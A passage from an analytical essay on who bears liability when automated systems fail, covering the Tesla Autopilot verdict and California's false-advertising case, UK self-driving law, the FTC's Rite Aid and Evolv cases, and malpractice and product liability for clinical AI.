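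Tesla's point about 2019 technology is a good answer to the complaint about emergency braking but a weaker one to the complaint about lockouts, because lockouts needed only a change to an existing rule. Even so, nobody could prove what McGee would have done without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and people have run that stop sign in ordinary cars.

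The argument about incentives is weaker. The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to enforce a limit already in its own manual, and did not argue that it should have sold the car without Autopilot. Enforcing the limit would still have made attentive drivers less safe if Autopilot helps them on such roads, and a court hearing a case about one crash is poorly equipped to determine whether it does.

Drivers' use of the accelerator will keep coming up in these disputes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Model 3 driver in Texas fully pressed the pedal before the car hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman.

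### A third of the fault and $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports that the jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Florida does not apply joint and several liability to such cases, so Tesla owed only its 33% share of the $129 million, about $42.6 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

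Tesla could have paid much less. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the case was still pending in August.

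The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups support Tesla there, objecting to a duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla has argued that the Constitution caps the punitive award at the amount of the compensatory damages.

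| Possible result for Tesla | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive award limited to three times compensatory | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive award limited to the same sum as compensatory | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive award | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |

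If the court removes the punitive award, Tesla will owe less than the $60 million it refused to pay, leaving aside legal costs. Tesla also wants a smaller compensatory award, which would reduce its share to about $23 million. It would owe nothing if the court reversed the verdict entirely.

Economists usually defend punitive damages as a way to make up for the harms a company doesn't pay for. If it pays for only one in five, each payment has to be five times the harm to give it the right incentive. Tesla's total is 5.7 times its share of the compensation, so by this reasoning the award is right if Tesla avoids paying in about five of every six comparable cases. Nobody outside the company can check whether it does, because it settles many of these cases confidentially.

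Tesla has kept settling lawsuits since the verdict. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) covered one settlement in September. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) describes the same case, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, so a jury would have heard about the name "Autopilot" and Musk's promises. Confidential settlements compensate victims, but future buyers learn little from them about how often the system fails.

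### California's case about two names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It did not have to prove that the advertising had caused a crash. From May 2021, Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It had also said that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which no Tesla with these features could do.

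The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, seven years after Tesla introduced the second name. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued that the DMV had known about both names for years and that the company had relied on the DMV's implicit approval. Tesla also argued that the case violated its right to free speech.

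An administrative law judge, who decides disputes between state agencies and the companies they regulate, heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026), and proposed a 30-day suspension of the company's licences to make and sell cars in California.

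The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a milder penalty on 16 December. The DMV accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations. On 17 February, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it kept both licences.

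Tesla complied but sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla also criticised the DMV for calling no consumers as witnesses and relying almost entirely on a law professor.

A lack of evidence about individual consumers has hurt Tesla's customers more than it hurt the DMV. California buyers are suing over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group because they could not show that every buyer had seen the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Their case continues, but few people will pay for their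 own lawsuit over the price of a software package. If buyers cannot sue jointly and no regulator acts, a vendor may pay almost nothing for a false claim that costs each buyer a few thousand dollars.

### Britain draws the line before the sale

The British Parliament tried to settle responsibility in advance with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives and for keeping it up to standard.

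The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or hits someone. That protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for non-driving matters, such as insurance.

This immunity concerns criminal law. Compensation falls under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay victims when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove a design defect, as Benavides's family did over more than four years of litigation.

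Under the 2024 Act, a company can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator. The Act lets ministers reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and it makes it an offence for a company to market a car in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. A carmaker therefore cannot advertise a car as self-driving while telling owners in the manual that they are responsible for everything it does.

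However, the Act would have done little for someone in Benavides's position. McGee's car would not have met the Act's test for self-driving, so he would have remained the responsible driver, and the victims would still have had to sue Tesla under ordinary product liability law.

Most of this system is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. At the end of 2025 it was still gathering evidence for the detailed rules. There is no record yet of how the authorised companies behave or how the immunity affects safety.

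### Carmakers that volunteer to pay

Some manufacturers have accepted responsibility without waiting for a law. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The promise carried little risk at the time because Volvo had no car with that mode on sale.

Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, caused while engaged. It began selling the system in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. Drive Pilot let drivers watch a film in slow motorway traffic, but they had to take over within about ten seconds of an alert.

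Like the indemnity in the discharge-letter example, Mercedes's promise was a credible signal of quality, because a company with an unreliable system would have lost money on it. But Mercedes also limited its risk by restricting when the system worked. In the United States it ran only on suitable motorways, in good conditions, at up to 40 miles per hour. The promise was good evidence that Drive Pilot was safe in a traffic jam, but it was little help in comparing Mercedes's technology with Tesla's on a road like Card Sound Road.

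The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Many buyers apparently preferred systems that did more, even though those systems, unlike Drive Pilot, left them responsible. However, drivers are a poor test of the argument for buyer liability, because their insurers pay for most of the damage they cause.

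In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD made a narrower offer, to cover losses from crashes during automated parking in China. Parking accidents are frequent, happen at low speed and cost little, so the risk is easy to price. A vendor of hospital AI could probably make a similar offer for billing errors long before it could make one for missed tumours.

### What changed the marketing

Tesla kept the name "Autopilot" throughout the years when drivers took most of the blame for crashes. The economic models predict this, because Tesla had already made the sale and someone else paid for the crash. Drivers could have punished Tesla by buying other cars, but only if they had expected to crash.

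The $243 million Miami verdict was large enough for Tesla to notice. At the $99 a month Tesla typically charges for FSD, it equals a year's fees from about 205,000 subscribers. Yet Tesla was still using "Autopilot" in California four months later. The verdict set damages for one crash but didn't order Tesla to change its advertising, and Tesla could put off paying by appealing. Given the complaints about the design, Tesla could also reasonably doubt that a new name would have changed the result.

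The DMV asked for one specific change, gave Tesla 60 days to make it and threatened to stop its sales in California for a month. Changing a word costs far less than losing a month of sales, and Tesla met the deadline. The earlier switch to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" also followed the DMV's accusations. Of the three pressures, the regulator's is by far the most likely to have changed the names.

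Tesla may have had other reasons to give up the Autopilot name. The verdict had made it riskier to defend before another jury. Tesla had also stopped selling Autopilot as a product in the United States and Canada early in 2026 and was steering customers towards a paid FSD subscription, so it may have lost little by dropping the name.

Europe shows the same pattern. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla began calling FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, to help win approval for the system there. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April but said that a car using it is not self-driving. Tesla needed permission to sell the system, so regulators could influence the name without waiting for a crash or a misled customer.

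None of this shows that the new names have made drivers pay more attention, which would require crash data from before and after the change. Tesla also still sells the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American website, rather than under the European name.

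## Rite Aid and Evolv: one buyer and one seller before the same regulator

The FTC, which brought the Workado case, can also act against a company for how it uses a product it bought. In December 2023 it brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. In November 2024 it brought one against Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners that screen pupils at more than 800 American schools.

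Both cases rest on a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness doesn't require a false statement, so the FTC can bring an unfairness claim against a careless buyer. Both companies settled, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

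### Rite Aid's watchlist

The FTC says that Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, and its federal court complaint describes how the system worked (FTC, 2023).

1. Staff added photographs of people they suspected of crimes to a database, which came to hold at least tens of thousands of people.
2. Cameras photographed customers as they entered or walked around a store, and the software compared their faces with the database.
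3. The software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, which Rite Aid had chosen in consultation with its vendors, the software sent an alert to employees' phones.
4. The alert showed both photographs and an instruction. The usual instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

The alerts generally left out the confidence score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a weak one.

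A system like this can produce many false alerts even if it is very accurate. Suppose a store has 1,000 visitors a day and the database holds 20,000 people, so the software makes 20 million comparisons a day. If it wrongly matches one pair in a million, a vendor could truthfully call it 99.9999% accurate, but it would still raise 20 false alerts a day.

Rite Aid's employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. In the same months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that added the photograph. A photograph that a Bronx store added in May 2020 set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

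Acting on false alerts, employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and ordered them to leave. They searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so distressed. They called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a photograph employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair."

The complaint says that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were especially likely to be harmed by the system. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of the stores that used the system were in such areas. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas and alerts for photographs filed under women's names were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores. These scores are indirect evidence, because Rite Aid kept too few records for anyone to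 calculate how often the system was wrong about each group.

### What Rite Aid did not ask

Rite Aid bought the technology from two vendors, which the complaint does not name. According to the FTC, it asked neither for test results. The first vendor's contract stated that it made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product's facial recognition, and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Alerts from the second vendor's software warned that it had found only a "PROBABLE match".

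Rite Aid could have learned a lot without the vendors' help. It tried the first system in a few stores before expanding, but did not count the false alerts. An internal presentation in favor of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance."

Rite Aid was also the least-cost avoider for much of the harm. It told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and let them add blurry and badly lit photographs, even though its first vendor had warned that photo quality was extremely important. It could have displayed the confidence scores, deleted photographs that kept causing false alerts, or trained staff to compare faces. A vendor's laboratory test using good photographs would have missed most of these problems.

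The vendors told Rite Aid, in capital letters, not to rely on the accuracy of their systems, and it bought them anyway. The simplest explanation is that a false alert did Rite Aid very little harm, since the customer suffered the humiliation. This supports the argument that buyers who don't bear the consequences of errors won't look for them. The complaint does not accuse the vendors of exaggerating, so the case provides little evidence about whether liable buyers can stop deceptive marketing.

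### The ban and its effect on other companies

The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them, and tell the companies it had shared them with to do the same. If Rite Aid later adopts any automated system that uses biometric data to flag people as security risks, it must tell customers and control the system's risks, or stop using the system. The FTC did not fine the company, which had filed for bankruptcy two months before the complaint.

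The ban changed little at Rite Aid. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* quotes a statement in which the company called the system a pilot programme and said it had stopped using it more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. Reuters had published an investigation of the system in July 2020, and Rite Aid told the reporters that the cameras were off. Rite Aid may therefore have ended the practice because of public blame, long before the regulator acted. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban.

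The case could still matter if it made other retailers more careful. The FTC listed Rite Aid's failures in published guidance for businesses, so a retailer's lawyers can easily see what it expects. But nobody seems to have measured whether retailers now ask for accuracy tests more often, or whether vendors have dropped their disclaimers or begun to publish error rates from real stores. A retailer could also respond by giving up facial recognition, which would protect customers from false alerts but wouldn't reward vendors for making better products.

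The order treats the operators better than many of the cases described earlier did. The FTC blamed Rite Aid for poor training and missing information, and did not pursue the employees who had confronted customers. It did not pursue the vendors either. They kept whatever Rite Aid had paid them, and their disclaimers would have made it hard for Rite Aid to recover the money.

### Evolv's claims and the missed knife

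Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. It is meant to tell a gun from a laptop, so visitors can walk through without emptying their pockets. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

The complaint also disputed the claim that Express was not a metal detector. In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, it called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal and harmless metal objects can set them off. EFF puts the typical price at tens of thousands of dollars a year, about five times that of a traditional metal detector.

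In October 2022 a student at a school in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past an Express scanner and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The school had to choose between missing knives and searching many harmless bags, a choice that Evolv's advertising had implied schools could avoid.

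The labour claim may have mattered as much as the one about weapons. KSL reports that one Utah district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for staff to run the scanners, so staff account for 78% of the four-year total of $1.28 million. If a district budgets for a 70% saving on staff and doesn't get it, the shortfall can be larger than the cost of the scanners.

### A favourable report that Evolv helped to write

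School districts that wanted independent evidence could read a March 2022 report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. It gave Express 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called the report "third party validation" from a "fully independent third party".

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes how Evolv and NCS4 produced the test results. IPVM, which investigates security products, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents showing that Evolv paid NCS4 for the test. Two sources estimated the price at about $20,000. Evolv also drafted the scoring criteria, which gave features such as working lights more weight than detecting weapons. A high average score could therefore hide poor weapons detection, which mattered most to a school.

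After the test, Evolv and NCS4 exchanged at least 14 drafts and produced a public version and a private one. The public version left out the results for knives and the evaluators' recommendation of "full-transparency to potential customers". IPVM says the scanner found 53% of the knives tested, while NBC Chicago gives the figure as 58%. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, reports that the scanner detected certain pistol models only 92% of the time.

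Evolv replied that the details would have shown attackers how to get past the scanners, and that it had never asked for changes to the scores. But IPVM found an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a score. Evolv's security argument is a reasonable defence for withholding which knives get through, but it does not explain why the report failed to mention that Evolv had paid for it. NCS4 said that evaluators had approved every change to their comments, and that its reports were not "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised this one as such.

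The FTC's complaint includes a separate count about the report. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv did not disclose that it had helped design the test, had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings, and had sponsored lunches at NCS4 conferences. A buyer that followed the advice of supporters of buyer liability and asked for third-party test results would have received this report.

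### What a school district could find out before buying

| What the district needed to know | How it could find out |
| --- | --- |
| How often pupils' bags set off false alarms | Run a trial for a few days |
| How many staff the scanners need | Run the same trial |
| Which weapons get through | Have adults carry test weapons through at the setting the school will use |
| What NCS4 found about knives | Ask Evolv for the private report and sign a confidentiality agreement |
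| Who paid for the NCS4 report | Request the university's records |

False alarms are easy to discover because they are common. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* cites records showing that the scanners in Dorchester County, Maryland, raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months. Staff found 123 weapons, or one for every 272 alerts. A one-week trial would have shown the district that nearly a quarter of scans set off an alarm.

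Missed weapons are harder to notice. A school can run the scanners for a month and find a few knives without knowing how many weapons they missed. Prince William County schools found 72% fewer knives and other non-firearm weapons in their first year with Evolv, but students may have stopped bringing them or the scanners may have missed some.

Deliberate tests solve much of this problem. If a scanner detects knives 53% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 99.8% chance of exposing at least one miss. If it detects a pistol 92% of the time, testers would need 36 attempts for a 95% chance. They would also have to use many kinds of weapon, since the scanner never detected some of the knives in the NCS4 test.

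At least one district did this. Lawrence Fernandez, who runs security for schools in Madera, told Cera and Koppelman that law enforcement officers had walked through the machines with "every weapon imaginable". Small knives could get through on the less sensitive settings, but he was satisfied and wanted to buy more scanners. An investment fund affiliated with the article's publisher owned Evolv shares, so the publisher had a reason to find happy customers. Fernandez's account still shows that a school district can test a scanner's basic performance without technical expertise.

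A district would have been much less likely to discover who paid for the NCS4 report, because officials would have had to suspect a university research centre and request its emails. Those who read the private report could not share it with other districts, so each district had to repeat the work.

A district that discovered the problems after signing could not easily leave. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) notes that the multi-year school contracts gave districts no right to cancel, and that Evolv could demand all the remaining fees from a district that left early.

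### Sixty of 65 school customers stayed

The settlement prohibits Evolv from making misleading claims about its products. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) shows that Evolv can still advertise detection rates or labour savings if it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv also had to give some school customers 60 days to cancel. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

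The right to cancel applied to contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded any district that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. It probably left these districts out because they had the best opportunity to discover how Express performed. But a month's pilot reveals false alarms much more reliably than missed knives.

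The FTC could not easily have obtained refunds. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the part of the law the FTC used against Evolv allows only orders about present and future conduct. Ferguson thought that letting schools out of their remaining payments was just within that limit. Holyoak thought it went too far and dissented from that part of the order.

Evolv (2025) reported that only five of the 65 customers who could cancel did so. Those five accounted for 24 scanners and about $445,000 a year in revenue. Four of the 65 bought more scanners. The eligible contracts had made up about 4% of Evolv's recurring revenue, and the cancelled ones roughly 0.4%.

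One possible reason so few left is that the scanners were useful even though the advertising was misleading. Officials who had used them for two years had better evidence of their usefulness than the advertising provided. Cancelling also brought no refund for past years, and a district that left still had to find and pay for another way to screen students. Administrators would also have had to admit that they had bought the wrong product. We can't tell from the figures which of these explanations is right, but they do show that learning about an FTC accusation is not enough to make most buyers leave.

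Evolv had begun to soften its slogans before the settlement. Cera and Koppelman describe how, after IPVM's reporting, the company replaced its promise to "end the active shooter and terrorist threat" with "creating safer experiences". The press had exposed the test results, and the order then made it risky for Evolv to return to its old claims. Schools' purchasing decisions seem to have contributed little to the change.

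### Other vendors and the Rytr reversal

Atleson (2025), in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, counts at least 13 FTC cases since 2023 over deceptive claims about AI and other automated tools. Atleson was the FTC's lead lawyer against Evolv and now works for a private law firm. He points out that Evolv and three of the vendors in later cases sold to businesses or other organisations. The FTC has usually tried to protect small and medium-sized businesses, on the assumption that big companies can look after themselves. Rite Aid was a big company, but it didn't ask how accurate its facial recognition technology was.

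One of the three was IntelliVision, which the FTC accused in December 2024 of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used images of about 100,000 people. A buyer could have checked the claim about bias, because a US government laboratory tests facial recognition software and publishes error rates for different groups, but checking the number of faces would have required access to the vendor's training data.

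The other two cases were against accessiBe and Workado. In January 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its software could make websites accessible to disabled people. Workado had to notify its customers, but the proposed order contained no large penalty. The FTC did not excuse Workado on the grounds that customers could have tested its detector themselves.

The FTC has continued to bring such cases since the change of government. According to the law firm WSGR's summary of his statements, Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, holds that the FTC should act against false claims but should not use its powers to regulate AI aggressively. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which had sold small businesses software that it said could handle calls in place of human sales staff.

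In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past cases that "unduly burden AI innovation." That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews. In 2024 a divided Commission, with Ferguson dissenting, had accused Rytr of giving users the means to post fake reviews and barred it from selling the feature. The Commission now said the original complaint had not met the legal requirements.

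Rytr's customers had not complained that the software failed to work. The FTC had held a vendor responsible for what malicious users might do with a product that worked as advertised, which is the weakest ground for vendor liability. Setting aside the Rytr order therefore doesn't prevent further cases like Evolv's. It is less clear whether the FTC would bring another case like Rite Aid's, which relied on unfairness rather than a false claim.

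### Public buyers as regulators

Schools and other public bodies must follow detailed purchasing rules, so governments are tempted to use those rules to regulate AI. In its National AI Strategy, for example, the British government expects public buyers to purchase AI "confidently and responsibly". The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls this approach a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible but wrong idea. Orla Lynskey sets out his argument in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal.

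Sanchez-Graells's first objection is that a purchasing office normally works for the department that wants the product. If a welfare department wants an AI system, its purchasing staff are badly placed to refuse. The department and the vendor can also change how they use the system after they sign the contract, but most purchasing law applies before then.

He also doubts that public buyers can set the rules. Government policy says that AI should be fair, safe and accountable, but a contract needs specific requirements. Buyers without technical guidance fall back on industry standards, and where no standard exists, the vendor interprets the requirements it is supposed to meet.

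The Evolv case illustrates this second problem because the vendor designed the criteria for the test that buyers relied on. But Sanchez-Graells's argument is stronger for goals such as fairness, which people define in different ways, than for a scanner's ability to find a knife. Madera's officials did not need a national standard to learn which weapons got through. Sanchez-Graells also argues from how institutions work, without measuring how public buyers have performed.

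He proposes an independent regulator that would certify AI systems and authorise their use in the public sector. One competent test could then serve every buyer. If Evolv's 65 eligible school customers had split the cost of a $20,000 test, each would have paid about $308. The regulator would need enough expertise and independence to avoid NCS4's reliance on vendors.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI are more optimistic about buyers. Their *Secure by Demand Guide*, published in August 2024, notes that companies buying software often ask how well a vendor protects its own network but not whether its product is secure. The guide suggests questions to ask before, during and after a purchase, such as whether the product supports logins that require more than a password, whether the vendor will supply a list of the product's software components, and whether the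 vendor publishes a policy for handling reports of security flaws.

Buyers can check most of the answers without being experts, and a vendor that improves its product for one large customer usually improves it for everyone. Buyers of AI could ask similar questions. Evolv's customers could have asked who paid for the NCS4 test, requested the full report, and insisted on a right to cancel if the scanners missed too many test weapons. A false written answer would also have given them evidence to use in court.

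The guide does not measure whether buyers who follow it get safer software. It also works best for features that a product either has or lacks. A buyer can confirm in minutes that a login system accepts a second factor, but measuring an AI tool's error rate takes a trial, and a hospital may need many diagnosed cases for one. Someone must then decide what error rate is acceptable. Rite Aid could have asked every question on such a list and still ignored the answers, because the harm from mistakes fell on its customers.

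### When a misled buyer sues

A buyer that relied on a false claim can try to recover its money from the vendor. *LLM let you down?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains why this is difficult in England. Software contracts usually exclude or limit the vendor's liability, often including liability for what its sales staff said before the sale. Such disputes rarely reach court, because the buyer has little to gain even if it proves the product was bad.

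In English law, a misled buyer can recover damages without proving fraud. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a vendor that made a false statement before the contract must pay for the resulting loss unless it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A contract can exclude this liability only if the exclusion is reasonable, but courts often accept exclusions that two businesses have negotiated.

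No contract can exclude liability for the vendor's own fraud. To win, the buyer must show that the vendor made a false statement knowingly, or without caring whether it was true, and that the buyer relied on it and lost money. The court tries to put the buyer back where it was before the fraud, so the vendor could have to refund every licence fee and pay for further losses.

Fraud is hard to prove when a vendor makes a false claim about accuracy, because the vendor may sincerely believe a bad test. It can be easier to prove when the false claim is about the test itself. A company that pays for a report and helps edit it knows it did so. If it tells buyers the report is fully independent, they don't have to show what its engineers believed about the product.

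CMS expects many future claims to rely on implied representations, which are things a vendor's words or conduct suggest without stating. A vendor that recommends a chatbot for legal research might imply that it knows of no reason why the chatbot is unsuitable for that work. Investors have used this argument against banks that sold them complex financial products under similarly protective contracts. In *Loreley v Credit Suisse* (2023), investors lost at trial after arguing that the bank had implied things about its own honesty and about the quality of the mortgages behind their securities.

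Warnings make such a claim even harder. Rite Aid could hardly have argued that its first vendor implied the system was accurate, because the contract said the opposite. A vendor can therefore advertise boldly and protect itself by disclaiming everything in the contract, unless the buyer can point to a specific lie.

A buyer that sues successfully recovers its own losses, which may be much smaller than the harm to others. The Utah district's lease cost $280,000 over four years, and a fraud trial could easily cost more. A student stabbed with a knife the scanner missed would need a separate claim, as would a customer whom Rite Aid's staff wrongly accused of theft.

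## Hospitals and doctors as buyers of clinical AI

Hospitals ought to be among the best buyers of AI. A large hospital employs specialists and statisticians, keeps years of records of cases with known outcomes, and has lawyers to read its contracts. Injured patients regularly sue it, and it can pay damages. If the threat of liability leads any buyers to demand evidence, it should lead hospitals to do so.

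### Why patients sue the doctor first

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the injury. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. A doctor who acts on a program's bad advice is therefore liable only if competent colleagues would have questioned it. The hospital is normally liable for malpractice by the doctors it employs, and the patient can also sue it for its own failures, such as neglecting to update software.

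Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that in most American states the provider is still the liable party when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, 2026).

Makers of drugs and medical devices have a further protection, the learned intermediary doctrine. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product might hurt. But when patients can get a product only through a doctor, most American courts let the manufacturer warn the doctor instead, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk. If that warning was adequate, a patient who never heard about the risk has a claim only against the doctor. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill, would give AI developers a comparable shield if they publish details of how their models work.

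The doctrine suits drugs better than AI. A doctor who reads on a drug label that a pill is dangerous for people with kidney disease can check the patient's kidneys. But if a radiologist is warned only that a scan-reading program sometimes misses tumours, she can't tell from the warning which scan to distrust.

### Suing the software company

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, by the Stanford researchers Mello and Guha (2024), reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. Patients who sued developers ran into several problems. Courts hesitate to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object. Most states also expect the patient to describe a reasonable, safer design. The patient has to show how and why the program went wrong, not just that it gave a wrong answer,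 and this is very hard with an opaque model. For certain devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already reviewed, federal law blocks injury claims in state courts.

Patients' lawsuits over software do better when they can point to the defect on a screen. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a surgical patient at a Virginia hospital blamed the software that doctors used to enter orders. According to Crowell & Moring, the alleged defects concerned the start times of those orders. Mello and Guha report that the court upheld the claim that a defective interface had misled the doctors. A lawyer can't show a jury the weights of a neural network the way they can show a confusing menu.

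The Alabama Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023). HeartWise licensed heart-screening software to clinics. Staff ran tests and entered the results, and the software produced a report. It classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The claim against the physicians could go to trial, on the theory that they should have scrutinised the report or reached the right answer themselves. The negligence claim against HeartWise failed, partly because its licence left final medical decisions to the physicians. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the court describes a physician who "uses his or her medical judgment" after reading the report.

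The court relied on the licence to decide whether HeartWise owed the patient any duty over the diagnosis, even though he had not signed it. A vendor that uses the same terms may therefore gain protection against claims from patients as well as customers. Black, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, tells companies that such contracts can be useful defences and advises them to market AI as an adjunct to doctors' judgment. Mello and Guha found that other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers, so the result depends heavily on the state.

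In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. But plaintiffs still have difficulty describing a defect in medical devices in general. *Insulin Pump Manufacturer Wins Bid To Dismiss Negligence, Wrongful Death Suit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in April a federal judge in New York dismissed a case over a woman's death because her estate had not adequately pleaded a defective design.

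### The sepsis model hundreds of hospitals were using

Hospitals and their doctors thus bear most of the risk, so they should have a strong reason to test what they buy. The best-documented case concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and treating it early saves lives.

In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic already supplied software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

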